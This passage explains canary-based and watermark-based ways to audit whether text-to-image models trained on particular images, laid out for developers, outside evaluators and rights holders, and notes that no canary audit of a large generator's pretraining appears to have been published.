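Developers have the most options. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting canaries in the training run that produces the final model, so that the audit applies to the model people will use and needs no second run. Developers who don't want canaries in the final model can plant them in a second model trained with identical settings.

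An outside evaluator has to guard against a developer who wants a low score. The Zero-Run paper points out that a developer who knows which non-members the evaluator will use can train on them and weaken the test. To prevent this, the evaluator can flip a coin to decide whether to include each canary, give the developer only the included ones, and keep the others secret. The developer could still filter out the canaries it receives, so the evaluator also has to verify that the developer trained on them.

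Rights holders usually have neither the weights nor any say in training. The method of Ho and colleagues suits them because it works from marked pictures and generated images, though it also needs some models trained without the marked collection for comparison. In tests on fine-tuned models, it used 30 images from each suspect model and identified those trained on the marked collection with an average accuracy of 94.8%.

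A rights holder could come closer to a canary audit by preparing two versions of each picture, publishing one chosen by coin toss, and keeping the other secret. If a later model favors the published versions more often than chance would explain, it must have trained on some of them or on copies of them. If the developer never collected the pictures, the test would find nothing.

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a canary audit of a large text-to-image model's pretraining. In the closest work, researchers planted traces during fine-tuning or canaries in much smaller image models. It is too late to run a canary audit on the pretraining of large generators already in use, because their training sets are fixed.
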